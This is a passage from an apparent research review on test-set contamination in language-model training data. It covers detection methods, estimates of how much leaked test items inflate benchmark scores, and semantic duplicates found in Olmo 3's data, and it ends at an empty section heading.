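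They called an item clean if η was below 20%, dirty if it was at least 80%, and suspicious in between. This rule ignores a stray matching phrase, but small edits can make it miss copied text too. Every 50-character stretch of the 89-character tweet includes at least part of "showed", so changing that one word lowers η from 100% to zero. *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (2023) warns of such misses and notes that GPT-4's developers also used a 50-character rule.

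Li, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *An Open-Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models*, found that exact matching missed too many copies. They searched the web for test items and checked whether the pages they found were in Common Crawl, a public web archive that supplies much of the text in pretraining corpora. They scored the overlap with a measure that allows for inserted phrases and different word forms, and counted an item as contaminated if it scored above 0.75. The altered tweet would almost certainly score above that threshold.

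Different methods can give very different contamination rates for the same test. HellaSwag asks a model to choose the most plausible continuation of a short text. Brown and colleagues flagged 1.5% of its items as contaminated and Li and colleagues 12.4%, while Xu and colleagues found none in a sample of 1,000. They searched different corpora, so their matching rules probably explain only part of the difference. *DataComp-LM* (2024), which introduced a large open corpus, concludes that a general rule is hard to specify because tests have many formats and what counts as contamination is partly subjective.

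### Matched passages and leaked answers

The last step is to check whether the matching document also contains the answer. Brown and colleagues' audit of GPT-3's training data shows why this is necessary. They had tried to remove test material from the data, but a bug left much of it in, and retraining the model would have cost too much. The audit flagged 99% of the items in QuAC, 94% in SQuAD 2.0 and 93% in DROP.

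These three tests consist of questions about a passage. Brown and colleagues inspected some of the matches by hand, and in every case the training data contained the passage but not the questions and answers. GPT-3 therefore could not have memorized the answers from those documents. At most, it had gained some background from the passage, which was in its prompt anyway.

Other matches were more serious. GPT-3's training data contained 132 items from the Winograd test, in which a model must identify what an ambiguous pronoun refers to. The items were in a different format from the test's.

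*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) searched for test inputs in C4, the web corpus used to pretrain T5, and counted a match only if the entire input appeared. In GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, the lowest and highest match rates both came from QNLI, in which a model must decide whether a sentence from Wikipedia answers a question. C4 contained 1.8% of the questions and 53.6% of the sentences. Wikipedia's sentences are all over the web, whereas the test's creators had to collect the questions.

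In *What's In My Big Data?*, Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) extended the search to ten corpora, including the Pile and RedPajama, which developers have also used for pretraining. They again found contamination in parts of GLUE and its harder successor, SuperGLUE. According to Li and colleagues, the two audits found contamination rates from 0% to over 50%.

The highest rate in Xu and colleagues' search was also for passages. They found 40.1% of SQuAD's passages in DCLM-baseline, the corpus from *DataComp-LM*, but only 2.8% in the Pile. In two successive web crawls from early 2025, they found 2.7% and then 33.0%. A rate found in one crawl is therefore not a reliable estimate of how much test material was in another model's training crawl.

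Leaked answers are more common for multiple-choice tests. For these, Xu and colleagues searched only for the question and then used a language model to sort the matches. Across all the tests, 82.6% of the dirty items in DCLM-baseline appeared with the correct answer in the test's own format, 10.9% appeared without an answer, and about 1% were false matches.

Li and colleagues found 29.1% of the items in MMLU, a broad knowledge test, and found 24.3% together with their answers. But they included the correct answer in each search query, which made pages with answers easier to find.

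### Rates for shifted test sets

Researchers often build shifted test sets from text that was already on the web, such as tweets that they pay people to label. A pretraining corpus can therefore contain a test's inputs without its labels.

For example, C4 contains 11.0% of SST-2's test inputs, though some of these may be very short comments that match by chance. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* found no cases in which C4 had picked up labels from copies of datasets on the web. SST-2 and the SST test in BOSS come from the same collection of film comments, so T5, which was pretrained on C4, had probably seen some of the SST comments before Yuan and colleagues tested it on them.

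IMDb's labels are derived from reviewers' star ratings, so a page that carries the original review may also show the answer. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* names IMDb as a dataset built from web text but gives no rate for it.

The broadest list of known cases comes from the CONDA workshop. *Data Contamination Report from the 2024 CONDA Shared Task* (Sainz, García-Ferrero and colleagues, 2024) compiles 566 reports from 23 contributors, covering 91 datasets and 42 corpora or models. A multilingual set of Amazon reviews appears in C4, the Pile, OSCAR and RedPajama. IMDb and Yelp reviews are listed only for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, whose training data is private. Sainz and colleagues count anything above 0% as contamination, and they warn that the entries are hardly comparable because contributors used different methods. Civil Comments and NewsQA (a set of questions about news articles) are missing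 from the list because nobody had reported on them, so their contamination rates remain unknown.

The list also includes SquadShifts, which Miller and colleagues published in 2020 to test how models trained on SQuAD handle new text. Contributors reported it in the same four corpora as the Amazon reviews. C4's web crawl predates SquadShifts, so C4 cannot contain a copy of the finished dataset. Most likely it contains text that Miller and colleagues later used. A shifted test can thus overlap with a model's training data even if the test is newer than the model.

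ANLI, one of the shifted entailment tests in BOSS, shows how much the corpus matters. People wrote its items over three rounds to defeat existing models. *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021) and *GLaM* (2021), which each describe a large Google model, use Brown and colleagues' method of counting matches. The table gives the percentage of items flagged.

| Audit | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
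|---|---|---|---|
| Brown and colleagues | 20.0 | 17.7 | 16.3 |
| *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* | 98.6 | 97.9 | 40.2 |
| *GLaM* | 96.2 | 96.8 | 49.7 |

The two later models had much larger training corpora than GPT-3, and Brown and colleagues had already removed some matching text. These differences may explain much of the gap. *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* also warns that a larger corpus produces more false matches under this method.

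*Lost in Inference* (2024) found that almost every ANLI item shared at least one 8-gram with the pretraining data it examined. The matches probably come mainly from ANLI's premises, which in the first two rounds are passages from Wikipedia. The people who built the test wrote the statements to be judged against those passages. The paper found little or no overlap for HANS, an entailment test that is also difficult but whose sentences come from templates rather than existing text.

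*A Rose by Any Other Name* (2024) nevertheless calls ANLI out-of-distribution because it was constructed adversarially. The paper concedes that contamination is possible but cites two studies which argue that the overlap does not show that the labels leaked. That is a fair defence of ANLI as a hard test, but it does not show that its text is unfamiliar.

Overlap can also distort a comparison between two tests. If a model has encountered answers from the shifted test but not from the reference test, its source drop may be too small, making it look more robust than it is. If only the reference test leaked, the model may look less robust than it is. Auditing a robustness claim therefore requires searching the pretraining data for items from both tests.

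### A leak in Olmo 3

Searches of pretraining data also miss data that developers add later. Olmo 3, whose developers publish all its training data, provides a recent example. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched that data for four tests. One was ZebraLogic, a set of 1,000 logic puzzles in which clues determine, for example, who lives in which house and owns which pet.

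They turned the puzzles and the training texts into vectors and inspected the training texts closest to each puzzle. At least 49.5% of the test set appeared verbatim in the data for reinforcement learning, a late stage of training in which a model is rewarded for good answers. For puzzles on grids of four by four or larger, the share was at least 70%. The Olmo developers had reported the model's ZebraLogic score and have since fixed the error.

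The model scored 18% on ZebraLogic after fine-tuning on example answers, 28.4% after training on preferences between answers, and 32.9% after reinforcement learning. Spiesberger and colleagues found no ZebraLogic puzzles in the preference data, so they attribute the first rise to better general reasoning. They think the leaked puzzles probably caused the final 4.5-point rise. That is plausible, but reinforcement learning also included other problems, and nobody has repeated that stage without the puzzles to separate the two effects.

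The leak was discovered because the data was public. Li and colleagues point out that OpenAI's contamination study of GPT-4 covered pretraining but not later fine-tuning, so it could not have found this kind of leak.

### Tests for closed models

When the data is private, an auditor can still look for signs of memorization in the probabilities a model assigns to text. In 2023, Oren and colleagues proposed a test that uses the order of a dataset's items. It applies when that order is arbitrary, so a model never trained on the file should not systematically assign it a higher probability than a shuffled order.

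The auditor joins the items into one long text in their published order and records its probability under the model, then shuffles the items many times and records the probability of each new order. With 99 shuffles, an uncontaminated model has a 1% chance of giving the published order the highest probability of all 100. If a model does give the published order the highest probability, it was probably trained on the published file.

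The order test controls false alarms well, but it detects only copies that preserve the published order. It might detect that a crawl had picked up the tweet dataset file, but it would miss the same tweets scattered over thousands of Twitter pages. A negative result is therefore especially uninformative for shifted tests built from existing web text.

Membership inference tries to determine whether a text was in the training data. The simplest version measures the model's loss on the text, assuming that a model better predicts text it has seen. But a model also predicts an ordinary sentence better than an unusual one, even if it has seen neither. Refinements try to correct for this, for example by focusing on the least expected words or by comparing the loss with how well a standard program compresses the text.

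Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning*, propose a test of whole datasets called CoDeC. It relies on the idea that an example from an unfamiliar dataset helps a model predict the next one, while an example from a memorized dataset adds little and may interfere. For each item x, the auditor measures its average log-probability per token alone and again after one or more other items c from the same dataset:

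Δ(x) = log p(x | c) − log p(x).

The CoDeC score is the share of items for which Δ is negative. If putting another tweet before each of 1,000 tweets lowers the model's confidence on 850 of them, the score is 85%. Zawalski and colleagues treat scores above 80% as a warning sign. Most datasets that a model had not been trained on scored below 20%, but some reached 60%, partly because one example from a very diverse dataset does little to help the model predict the next.

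In tests on 13 models with known training data, CoDeC scored a dataset from the training data higher than one from outside it 99.9% of the time, compared with 75.7% for plain loss and 89.6% for the compression method (chance is 50%). However, the unseen datasets were benchmarks, news and web pages published after the models' training cutoffs. They differed from the training data in age and often in kind, so this result alone does not show that CoDeC detects training on particular items.

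In a second experiment, Zawalski and colleagues fine-tuned four models on chosen datasets, and the scores for those datasets rose above 90%. But fine-tuning on some MMLU questions also produced high scores on MMLU questions the model had not been trained on. They accept that a high score can come from closely related data, so it does not prove that the dataset itself was in the training corpus.

This is a serious weakness in a method for detecting leaked items, but it may be useful for judging whether a benchmark is out-of-distribution. If seeing one tweet doesn't help a model predict another, the model may already be familiar with tweets in general, whether or not it was trained on these ones. CoDeC would then partly measure domain exposure, which n-gram search does not measure. Nobody appears to have tested it for that purpose on shifted test sets.

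### When a negative result means little

These methods do much worse in realistic audits. *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2026) cites Duan and colleagues (2024), who found that membership inference on pretraining data was close to chance. It also cites a study of 25 models in which only 201 of 335 audits (60%) gave the correct result.

The 25-model study found both false positives and false negatives. One method compares a suspect dataset with a second set that the model was not trained on. It wrongly flagged parts of MMLU and DROP as training data for versions of OLMo 2, possibly because the two sets differed in difficulty or style. Another method needed far more text than most tests contain. CoDeC gave nearly the same scores to the training and test portions of a dataset when a model had been trained on only one of them.

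Differences between the seen and unseen text can also make a method look better than it is. If all the seen articles date from before 2023 and all the unseen ones from after it, a detector can separate them by the events they mention, even if the model has memorized nothing. Shihab and colleagues therefore require a blind check, in which a classifier given only the texts tries to tell the two groups apart. If it succeeds, the audit is invalid. Six of their own comparisons failed this check because the seen and unseen texts came from different corpora.

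An audit may also simply be too small. Let α be the share of test items that the model was trained on, and let e be the average difference in detector score between seen and unseen items, measured in standard deviations of the unseen scores. To detect contamination 80% of the time with a 5% false-alarm rate, Shihab and colleagues estimate that an auditor needs about

m ≈ (2.486 / (α · e))²

items. If e is 0.5 and a tenth of the test leaked, m is about 2,500. If only a hundredth leaked, m is about 250,000, far more than most tests contain. With 1,000 items, the audit would miss most leaks that affect less than about 16% of the test. If seen items leave no trace in the scores, e is zero and no number of items is enough.

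The formula is only a rough guide, because the sample sizes it prescribed were unreliable in all nine comparisons that passed the blind check. Shihab and colleagues replaced it with simulations of the actual test. They are still right that "no evidence of contamination" means little unless the auditor also reports how much contamination the test could have detected.

Shifted test sets make the comparison with unseen text especially difficult. To audit the tweet test, an auditor needs closely similar tweets that were certainly not in the training data. Tweets from the same years may well have been in it. Tweets from after the training cutoff are safer, but they mention new people and events, so they may fail the blind check. Good controls would be easy to find if the model had been trained on very few tweets, but the auditor doesn't know whether it was if the training data is private.

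## How much seen test items raise scores

Finding test items in a model's training data does not show how much they raised its score. Suppose the data contained a share c of a test's items. Let a_seen be the model's accuracy on those items and a_unseen its accuracy on the rest. Its score on the whole test is c · a_seen + (1 − c) · a_unseen, and subtracting a_unseen gives

inflation = c · (a_seen − a_unseen).

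For example, if a fifth of the tweets in a test leaked, and the model labels 90% of those correctly but 70% of the others, the leak adds 0.2 × 20 = 4 percentage points to its accuracy.

One way to estimate how much seen test items raise a model's score is to search its training data for test items and compare its accuracy on flagged and clean ones. This works even for large models, but it assumes that the model would have done equally well on both groups without the leak, and the flagged items may be easier. The alternative is to train new models on data that contains randomly chosen test items, each repeated a known number of times. Random choice makes seen and unseen items equally hard on average, but the cost of training has kept most of these experiments small.

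### Comparing flagged and clean items

Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs*, searched the pretraining data of Llama 1 and Pythia for items from 13 tests. They compared flagged and clean items for four sizes of Llama 1 (7 to 65 billion parameters) and three of Pythia (1.4 to 12 billion). Their "estimated performance gain" is the score on the whole test minus the score on its clean items, the same quantity as the inflation above.

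The estimated gain depends on how much of an item has to match before it counts as contaminated. Singh and colleagues scored each item from 0 to 1 for how much it overlapped with the training data. They tried many thresholds and kept the one with the highest ratio of estimated gain to standard error. The estimated gain will be too low if the threshold is so high that contaminated items stay in the clean group, or so low that it flags items the overlap did not affect.

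Earlier methods add up all the matching pieces of an item, even if they come from unrelated documents. Singh and colleagues proposed counting only the longest match, as a share of the item's tokens. Their method found a significant gain in 54 of the 91 combinations of model and test, while the older methods found a significant gain in 33 to 37 of them. The improvement was clearest on tests of mathematics, programming and broad knowledge. Stock phrases probably explain part of the improvement, because a word problem made up of common phrases can match almost completely even if no document contains the problem. Its longest match, however, will be short.

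Searching only for long runs of shared text misses many contaminated test items. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, 67.9% of the items shared a run of eight tokens with Llama's training data, but only 33.8% shared a run of ten. Llama 65B did well on many of the items that shared a run of eight but not ten. When the search required runs of at least ten tokens, these items were counted as clean, and the estimated gain never exceeded about four points. Ignoring text that occurred only once in the training data hid gains in the same way. Singh and colleagues conclude that many developers have underestimated the effect of contamination on their models' scores.

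By their own estimates, seen test items raise Llama 65B's scores by 25 points on Big Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, 18 on the programming test HumanEval, and at least 10 on HellaSwag, MMLU and PIQA. For the Pythia models, the gains range from about 2 to 8 points. In about half the cases, including MMLU, larger models gained more than smaller ones. On HellaSwag and TriviaQA, the smaller Llama models gained more, probably because the larger ones already answered most items correctly.

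These gains probably don't come mainly from having seen the items. Under the threshold chosen for Llama 65B on Big Bench Hard, an item counted as contaminated even if its longest match covered just over 5% of its tokens. One GSM8K question that counted as contaminated for the larger Llama models is about assembling 57 cars and 73 motorcycles. Its longest match was a text that mentioned 73 motorcycles but 84 cars. Singh and colleagues think this match probably helped, since the two larger models solved the problem and the two smaller ones did not. But a text with a different number of cars is unlikely to have contained the answer.

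Flagged items can also be easier for reasons unrelated to a leak. On HellaSwag and PIQA, a model chooses the option it gives the highest probability, so a common phrase in the correct option may help even if the model never saw the item. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is correlational and that a search over many methods could favour one that flags easy items. Choosing the threshold by the strength of the effect also tends to exaggerate it.

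The comparison can also understate the gain from seen items. In a summary of earlier reports, Singh and colleagues list a Google model that scored up to 10.6 points lower on a whole test than on its clean items. Seeing test items is unlikely to have made the model that much worse, so differences in difficulty or small samples can evidently shift this kind of estimate by ten points.

Comparing each item with a reworded version of itself avoids the problem of unequal items. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, did this with published results for four tests. Rewording can itself make an item harder. On HellaSwag, even clean models scored about 21 points lower on the reworded items. To correct for this, they took the gap between original and reworded scores for versions of Llama 2 fine-tuned on the test items, and subtracted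 the gap for a Llama 2 model not fine-tuned on them. The remaining gap averaged 19 points, or 6 after a single pass through the test. Fine-tuning on a test's separate training examples produced no such gap.

Among 47 public models, none newer than 2024, the median gap was zero and the 95th percentile was 3.5 points. The largest gap was 16.4 points, for Qwen1.5-110B-Chat on GSM8K. These figures are much lower than the estimates for Llama 65B, but they measure something narrower. Llama 2 was also trained on web text, so the subtraction removes any leak that it shares with the other models. The method misses gains that carry over to the reworded items, too.

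### Adding test items in known doses

In *Data Contamination*, Magar and Schwartz (2022) ran an early controlled experiment on sentiment classification. They pretrained BERT on Wikipedia mixed with copies of film comments from SST-5, a five-class version of SST, each followed by its correct label. They then fine-tuned the model on labelled training comments and tested it on 1,000 comments from the pretraining data and 1,000 others. With 60 million tokens of Wikipedia and 200 copies of each comment, accuracy was almost 40 points higher on the seen comments than on the others.

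With 100 copies and ten times as much Wikipedia text, the difference was less than one point. Yet before fine-tuning, the model filled in the missing labels of seen comments 15 points more accurately than those of unseen ones. A model can therefore memorize answers without benefiting from them after fine-tuning.

*Investigating Data Contamination for Pre-training Language Models* (2024) reports experiments with small GPT-2 models on SST-2 and three other tests. It compared adding only the test inputs to the training data with adding both the inputs and their answers. Scores rose significantly when the answers were included. But performance fell when the leaked data appeared too often, according to Deng, Zhao and colleagues (2024) in *Unveiling the Spectrum of Data Contamination in Language Models*.

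Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, trained larger models and separately varied the number of copies of each leaked question, the number of parameters and the amount of other text. They combined questions from seven tests, most of them multiple-choice, and kept 10,000 questions out of training. They found near-duplicates in all the tests and removed them so that a leaked question would not give away the answer to an unseen one. The table shows accuracy in percent.

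| Parameters | Unseen | 4 copies | 12 copies | 32 copies | 144 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42.22 | 48.14 | 56.92 | 80.70 | 96.45 |
| 350 million | 44.72 | 55.69 | 69.90 | 89.20 | 95.50 |
| 774 million | 49.16 | 64.76 | 81.30 | 92.95 | 96.05 |
| 1.6 billion | 52.06 | 67.61 | 82.32 | 91.85 | 95.40 |

These models had about 20 training tokens per parameter, following the "Chinchilla" rule for making good use of a fixed amount of computation. Four copies of the test items raised the largest model's accuracy by more than 15 points. Bordt and colleagues infer from the 774-million-parameter model's result that a single copy could add up to three points.

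The larger models in the table also had more training text. Seen test items raise scores more in larger models, but less in models trained on more text. When every model had the same 7 billion tokens, four copies added 5 points for the smallest model and 20 for the largest. When the smallest model had twice the Chinchilla amount of text, 12 copies added 18 points, but at 15 times the Chinchilla amount they had no measurable effect. Many developers now train on far more text than the Chinchilla amount. Llama 3 70B, for example, had more than ten times as much.

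In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) extended such experiments to models with 8 billion parameters and up to 500 billion training tokens. They inserted test items between 0 and 256 times, along with other texts such as biographies. Again, larger models needed fewer copies to memorize an item, and more training text weakened the effect. With 100 billion tokens, a single copy raised accuracy on HellaSwag, PIQA and the factual-question test PopQA.

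Memorizing the leaked items did little to improve the models' accuracy on the rest of the test. Accuracy on unseen items rose slightly on PopQA and in some versions of HellaSwag, but it fell on WinoGrande, a pronoun test similar to Winograd. This supports using unseen items as a baseline in the inflation formula. If the leak had also improved accuracy on them, comparing seen and unseen items would understate its effect.

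### The form of the answer

Answers help less when they appear without their questions or in a different format. In *A Taxonomy for Data Contamination in Large Language Models*, GPT-2 Large did worse at summarization after training on the test summaries without their documents than with no leak. Wei and colleagues inserted some WinoGrande items as multiple-choice questions and tested the models on the same sentences with a gap to fill. Accuracy fell as the number of copies rose. A leaked file that labels tweets 0, 1 and 2 may likewise help little when a model has to answer "negative", "neutral" or "positive".

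Long answers are harder to memorize than short ones. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) pretrained models of 34 to 344 million parameters on data with up to 3,162 copies of the MATH test, a set of competition problems that require written-out solutions. Scores barely changed with ten copies or fewer but rose nearly to the maximum with about 100. Bordt and colleagues' model of similar size gained 11 points on their mixed tests from only four copies.

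A hundred copies of MATH is also a very large amount of test data, about 140 million tokens. That is about 2% of the largest model's training data and a fifth of the smallest's. The resulting scores also fell to the level of uncontaminated models when Schaeffer and colleagues reworded the problems or changed the numbers. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1, which makes a model choose its words more randomly, cut the scores of heavily contaminated models by a factor of up to 40. One wrong token can stop a model from reproducing a long memorized solution. Sentiment tests lack this protection against memorization because a sentiment label is a single word.

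Schaeffer and colleagues also describe a machine translation experiment by Kocyigit, Briakou and colleagues (2025), who added test sentences and their translations to the pretraining data of models with 1 and 8 billion parameters. This significantly inflated BLEU scores, which measure how closely a translation matches a reference translation. The inflation was greater for the larger model and for languages with little training text. The inflation formula may explain the difference between languages, since a model that translates unseen sentences poorly can gain more from memorized ones.

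### Timing and forgetting

Much of the effect of a leak can disappear during further training. Bordt and colleagues added test questions to a small model's training data for a limited period, then continued with clean text. After about five times the Chinchilla-optimal amount of clean text, the model was equally accurate on seen and unseen questions, even for questions that had been added 144 times. Part of the effect remained when the model trained repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens instead of new text.

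Bordt and colleagues repeated this with OLMo-7B, a larger model whose developers had published its training data and intermediate versions. Adding each question from four tests to the training data four times raised accuracy by an average of 17 points. They then continued the original training for 13% of its remaining length, which removed 87% of the gain.

Part of the explanation is weight decay, a common training technique that slightly shrinks all of a model's parameters at every step. If γ_i is the learning rate at step i and λ is the strength of the decay, the direct contribution of an update at step s has shrunk by step t to the fraction

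w = (1 − γ_{s+1} λ) · (1 − γ_{s+2} λ) · … · (1 − γ_t λ).

With a constant learning rate of 0.0003 and λ = 0.1, about 5% of the contribution remains after 100,000 steps. Early text can still influence the model indirectly, because it affects later updates. But the small models forgot even faster than this formula predicts. Bordt and colleagues estimate that by the end of training, OLMo-7B had probably forgotten the first 40% of its data and Llama 3 405B the first 10%.

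The effect of a leak depends on when it occurs in training. When Wei and colleagues inserted texts only in the first quarter of training, the final model had not memorized them. Inserting them only in the last quarter led to more memorization than spreading them over the whole run. Magar and Schwartz had found the opposite. In their experiment, comments in the first third of training raised accuracy by up to 17 points, and comments at the end did not raise it. This was partly because their learning rate declined during training, so late examples changed the model less. With a constant rate, late comments had more effect. Their training run was also very short, so the model had little time to forget the early comments.

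Fine-tuning can also overwrite memorized answers. When Schaeffer and colleagues fine-tuned their models on MATH's training problems, models with fewer than ten copies of the test in their pretraining data got better at predicting the test solutions, while models with more than ten got worse. When test items leak into the last stage of training, as ZebraLogic puzzles did in Olmo 3's reinforcement learning data, there is little or no later training to weaken their effect.

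### What memorization could explain on DynaSent

On DynaSent, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 74.46% and the fine-tuned T5-large 47.38%, a gap of 27.08 points. Suppose that memorized answers account for the whole gap and that the model gets every memorized item right. The inflation formula then gives

c = 27.08 / (100 − 47.38) ≈ 0.51.

GPT-3.5 Turbo would have to have memorized about 51% of the DynaSent test perfectly, or a larger share if its recall was imperfect. In Bordt and colleagues' largest model, 32 copies of each test item raised accuracy on those items by about 40 points. With that gain, 68% of DynaSent would have to have leaked. With the gain from 12 copies, the share would be 89%, and with the gain from four copies, even a leak of the entire test would not be enough. These are only rough guides, since larger models memorize more easily and training on more text makes memorization harder.

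The calculation assumes that leaked items are no easier than the others and that memorizing them does not help with the rest. More importantly, it uses T5's score in place of GPT-3.5 Turbo's score without exposure to the test, which nobody has measured. T5 may have done badly because the Amazon reviews taught it an unsuitable meaning of "neutral". If GPT-3.5 Turbo would have scored 65% without exposure, memorizing 27% of the items would be enough to raise its score to 74.46%, and the other 17.62 points of the gap would have a different cause. The 51% is therefore the share of items the model would need to have memorized for memorization to explain the whole gap, not an estimate of how much leaked.

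A leak of that size is possible, since a crawled copy of the dataset file would bring c to 1. Accuracy on the seen items would still have to rise by 27 points. Given the dose experiments, such a rise is unlikely if the model saw only a few copies early in a long pretraining run, but not if it saw many copies or the leak came near the end of training. Verbatim contamination is therefore unlikely to explain the whole DynaSent gap, though the arithmetic doesn't rule it out.

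The same method applies to other gains. If memorization alone explains a gain, the smallest share of test items the model must have memorized is the gain divided by the baseline's error rate. For GPT-3.5 Turbo's lead over T5-large, this share is 37% on the SemEval tweets but only 8% on SST, so a modest leak could explain the lead on SST. A small gain can still require a large leak if the baseline is accurate. In Calderon and colleagues' study of sentiment across domains, GPT-4 scored 94.7 and the best fine-tuned model scored 91.7. Memorization could explain those three points only if GPT-4 had memorized at least 36% of the test items.

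Contamination can also make a model look more robust when it affects the reference test and the shifted test equally. Suppose a model would score 90% on reviews and 50% on tweets without a leak, but has perfectly memorized 20% of each test. Its scores become 92% and 60%, and the source drop shrinks from 40 points to 32. Perfect memorization of a share c of both tests multiplies the drop by 1 − c, so a model would have to memorize half of each test to halve the drop. Xiao and Cheng found that contamination hardly changed how the 47 public models ranked, but a leak can make all the models look more robust without changing their ranking.

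## Reworded test items and practice on the test's task

Searches for shared wording cannot find a test item that someone has rephrased. The reworded version of the bus tweet, "The 38 failed to turn up again, that makes three this week. Just great.", shares at most two consecutive words with the original. Searches for matching 8-grams or 50-character stretches would both miss it. A model trained on the reworded tweet and its label would still have learned the answer to an item very close to the one in the test.

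*Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* showed in 2023 that fine-tuning a 13-billion-parameter model on reworded items from MMLU, GSM8K and HumanEval raised its scores on the original items. Spiesberger and colleagues later asked how common such semantic duplicates are in real training data, and whether training on them also helps with the rest of the test.

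### Searching by meaning

They searched Olmo 3's training data for duplicates of problems from two programming tests. MBPP contains short Python exercises for beginners, and CodeForces contains problems from programming competitions, often presented as a story. They searched a 1% sample of the pretraining data that kept the proportions of the original sources. They also searched all the data from the later stages of training, which included about two million prompts with example answers, 260,000 pairs of better and worse answers, and 169,000 prompts for reinforcement learning.

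As in their search for ZebraLogic puzzles, Spiesberger and colleagues compared vectors, and they ranked the training texts by their cosine similarity to each problem. Fewer than 1% of the candidate pairs with a similarity below about 0.35 were duplicates, but even above 0.8 the share was only 60% to 85%. They therefore had a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, judge candidate pairs, and they trained two smaller classifiers on its judgements. They also compared Gemini's labels with human labels for a small sample of pairs. The classifiers were more likely to miss a duplicate than to flag a pair wrongly. On held-out CodeForces pairs, 97% of the pairs they flagged were duplicates, but they missed 16% of the duplicates.

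Every MBPP problem and 77.5% of the CodeForces problems had at least one semantic duplicate among the 100 closest training texts. The single closest text was a duplicate for about 90% of the MBPP problems but only 28% of the CodeForces problems. Hard CodeForces problems were about as likely to have a duplicate as easy ones. The search covered only 1% of the pretraining data, so the true share for CodeForces is probably higher.

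These figures, however, depend on a broad definition of a duplicate. One MBPP exercise is to find the largest difference between the number of 0s and the number of 1s in any stretch of a binary string. The problem counted as its duplicate is to find the largest sum of any stretch of a list of numbers. The same algorithm solves both after replacing each 0 with 1 and each 1 with −1, but noticing this may be the hardest part of the exercise. Spiesberger and colleagues sorted 2,350 pairs by type. Pairs like this one, with the same algorithm but a different problem statement, made up 63.2% of the CodeForces pairs and 42.9% of the MBPP pairs. Plain rewordings in the same language made up 9.9% and 19.3%.

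The criterion in the final check was whether the training text gave "significant algorithmic insight" for a major part of the test problem. This is weaker than equivalence, where learning to solve one problem is enough to solve the other. It is therefore safer to read 77.5% as the share of CodeForces problems with at least a closely related problem in the training data.

Spiesberger and colleagues accept that many semantic duplicates may have arisen independently, which makes the figure for MBPP less alarming. Another MBPP exercise, for example, asks for the volume of a sphere, and almost any large collection of code will contain a function for that, whether or not anyone copied the test.

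### What standard filters miss

Developers usually try to remove test items from their training data. Spiesberger and colleagues compared what the reports on nine models or model families, from GPT-3 to Claude Opus 4.5, disclose about this. Every method that the reports describe looks for shared words or characters, using n-grams of length 10 to 20 where they give a length. Only the report on Gemini 2.5 mentions a check of meaning, without explaining how it works.

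Filters based on wording typically miss many semantic duplicates. Near-verbatim restatements made up only 15.3% of the classified CodeForces pairs and 2.2% of the MBPP pairs, and these filters are unlikely to catch the other types. A filter that caught everything related to MBPP would have to delete a good part of ordinary programming instruction.

Some developers now check meaning as well, at least for small datasets. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes a set of 1,535 training tasks for models that work in the command line. Its developers compared the tasks with 3,251 test items, about five million possible pairs, using exact matching, a search for near-duplicates and an assessment of meaning. By contrast, Spiesberger and colleagues had to consider about 350 million texts for each test problem, even with a 1% sample of the pretraining data.

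### Training on duplicates of half a test

Spiesberger and colleagues measured the effect on scores by fine-tuning Olmo 3 on duplicates of half the items in a test and then testing it on both halves. They used MBPP, ZebraLogic and the murder mysteries from MuSR, a test of reasoning over long stories. Each mystery is generated from a logic tree, and the model must decide which of two suspects is the murderer.

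They made the duplicates differently for each test. For MuSR, they generated a new story from the same tree, sometimes after changing one or more branches that did not affect the answer. For ZebraLogic, they reworded the clues, shuffled them, or replaced one category with another, such as colours with shapes. For MBPP, they rephrased the exercises and produced alternative Python solutions, which they ran against the test's own checks. Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger model, supplied worked reasoning for Olmo 3 to learn from.

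For each benchmark, they also measured accuracy on a second test from roughly the same field: TrueDetective (detective puzzles) for MuSR, ARC Challenge (school-level questions) for ZebraLogic, and HumanEval for MBPP. The table shows accuracy in percent, with ranges where there were several kinds of duplicate.

| Test and training data | Seen half | Unseen half | Second test |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR, before fine-tuning | 66.0 | 66.0 | 28.3 |
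| MuSR, verbatim copies | 87.9 | 87.3 | 27.7 |
| MuSR, semantic duplicates | 85.7–87.5 | 86.0–87.9 | 28.3–29.8 |
| ZebraLogic, before fine-tuning | 36.9 | 36.9 | 50.1 |
| ZebraLogic, verbatim copies | 48.4 | 43.4 | 49.5 |
| ZebraLogic, semantic duplicates | 28.0–39.2 | 28.4–36.8 | 49.3–50.7 |
| MBPP, before fine-tuning | 46.4 | 46.4 | 55.3 |
| MBPP, verbatim copies | 63.0 | 48.8 | 49.2 |
| MBPP, semantic duplicates | 55.1 | 53.6 | 67.0 |

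On MuSR, accuracy rose by about 20 points on stories whose duplicates were in the training data, and by just as much on the others. TrueDetective scores barely changed. On ZebraLogic, semantic duplicates didn't meaningfully improve accuracy, and combining all three changes lowered it by more than eight points. Verbatim copies helped on ZebraLogic, but the leak had already put about half the puzzles into Olmo 3's training data, so the model's starting score was already contaminated.

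Training texts that were merely similar to the test items helped much less. On MuSR, three sets of such texts left accuracy between 65.3% and 68.6%. Accuracy rose by 2.4 points on MBPP and fell to 22.9% on ZebraLogic.

Spiesberger and colleagues call the overall pattern shallow generalization, meaning that a model improves on unseen items from the same benchmark but not on related benchmarks. If web-scale training data contains enough near-equivalents of test items, a rising score would partly reflect familiarity with that benchmark, even if the model has memorized none of its answers.

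### A realistic share of duplicates

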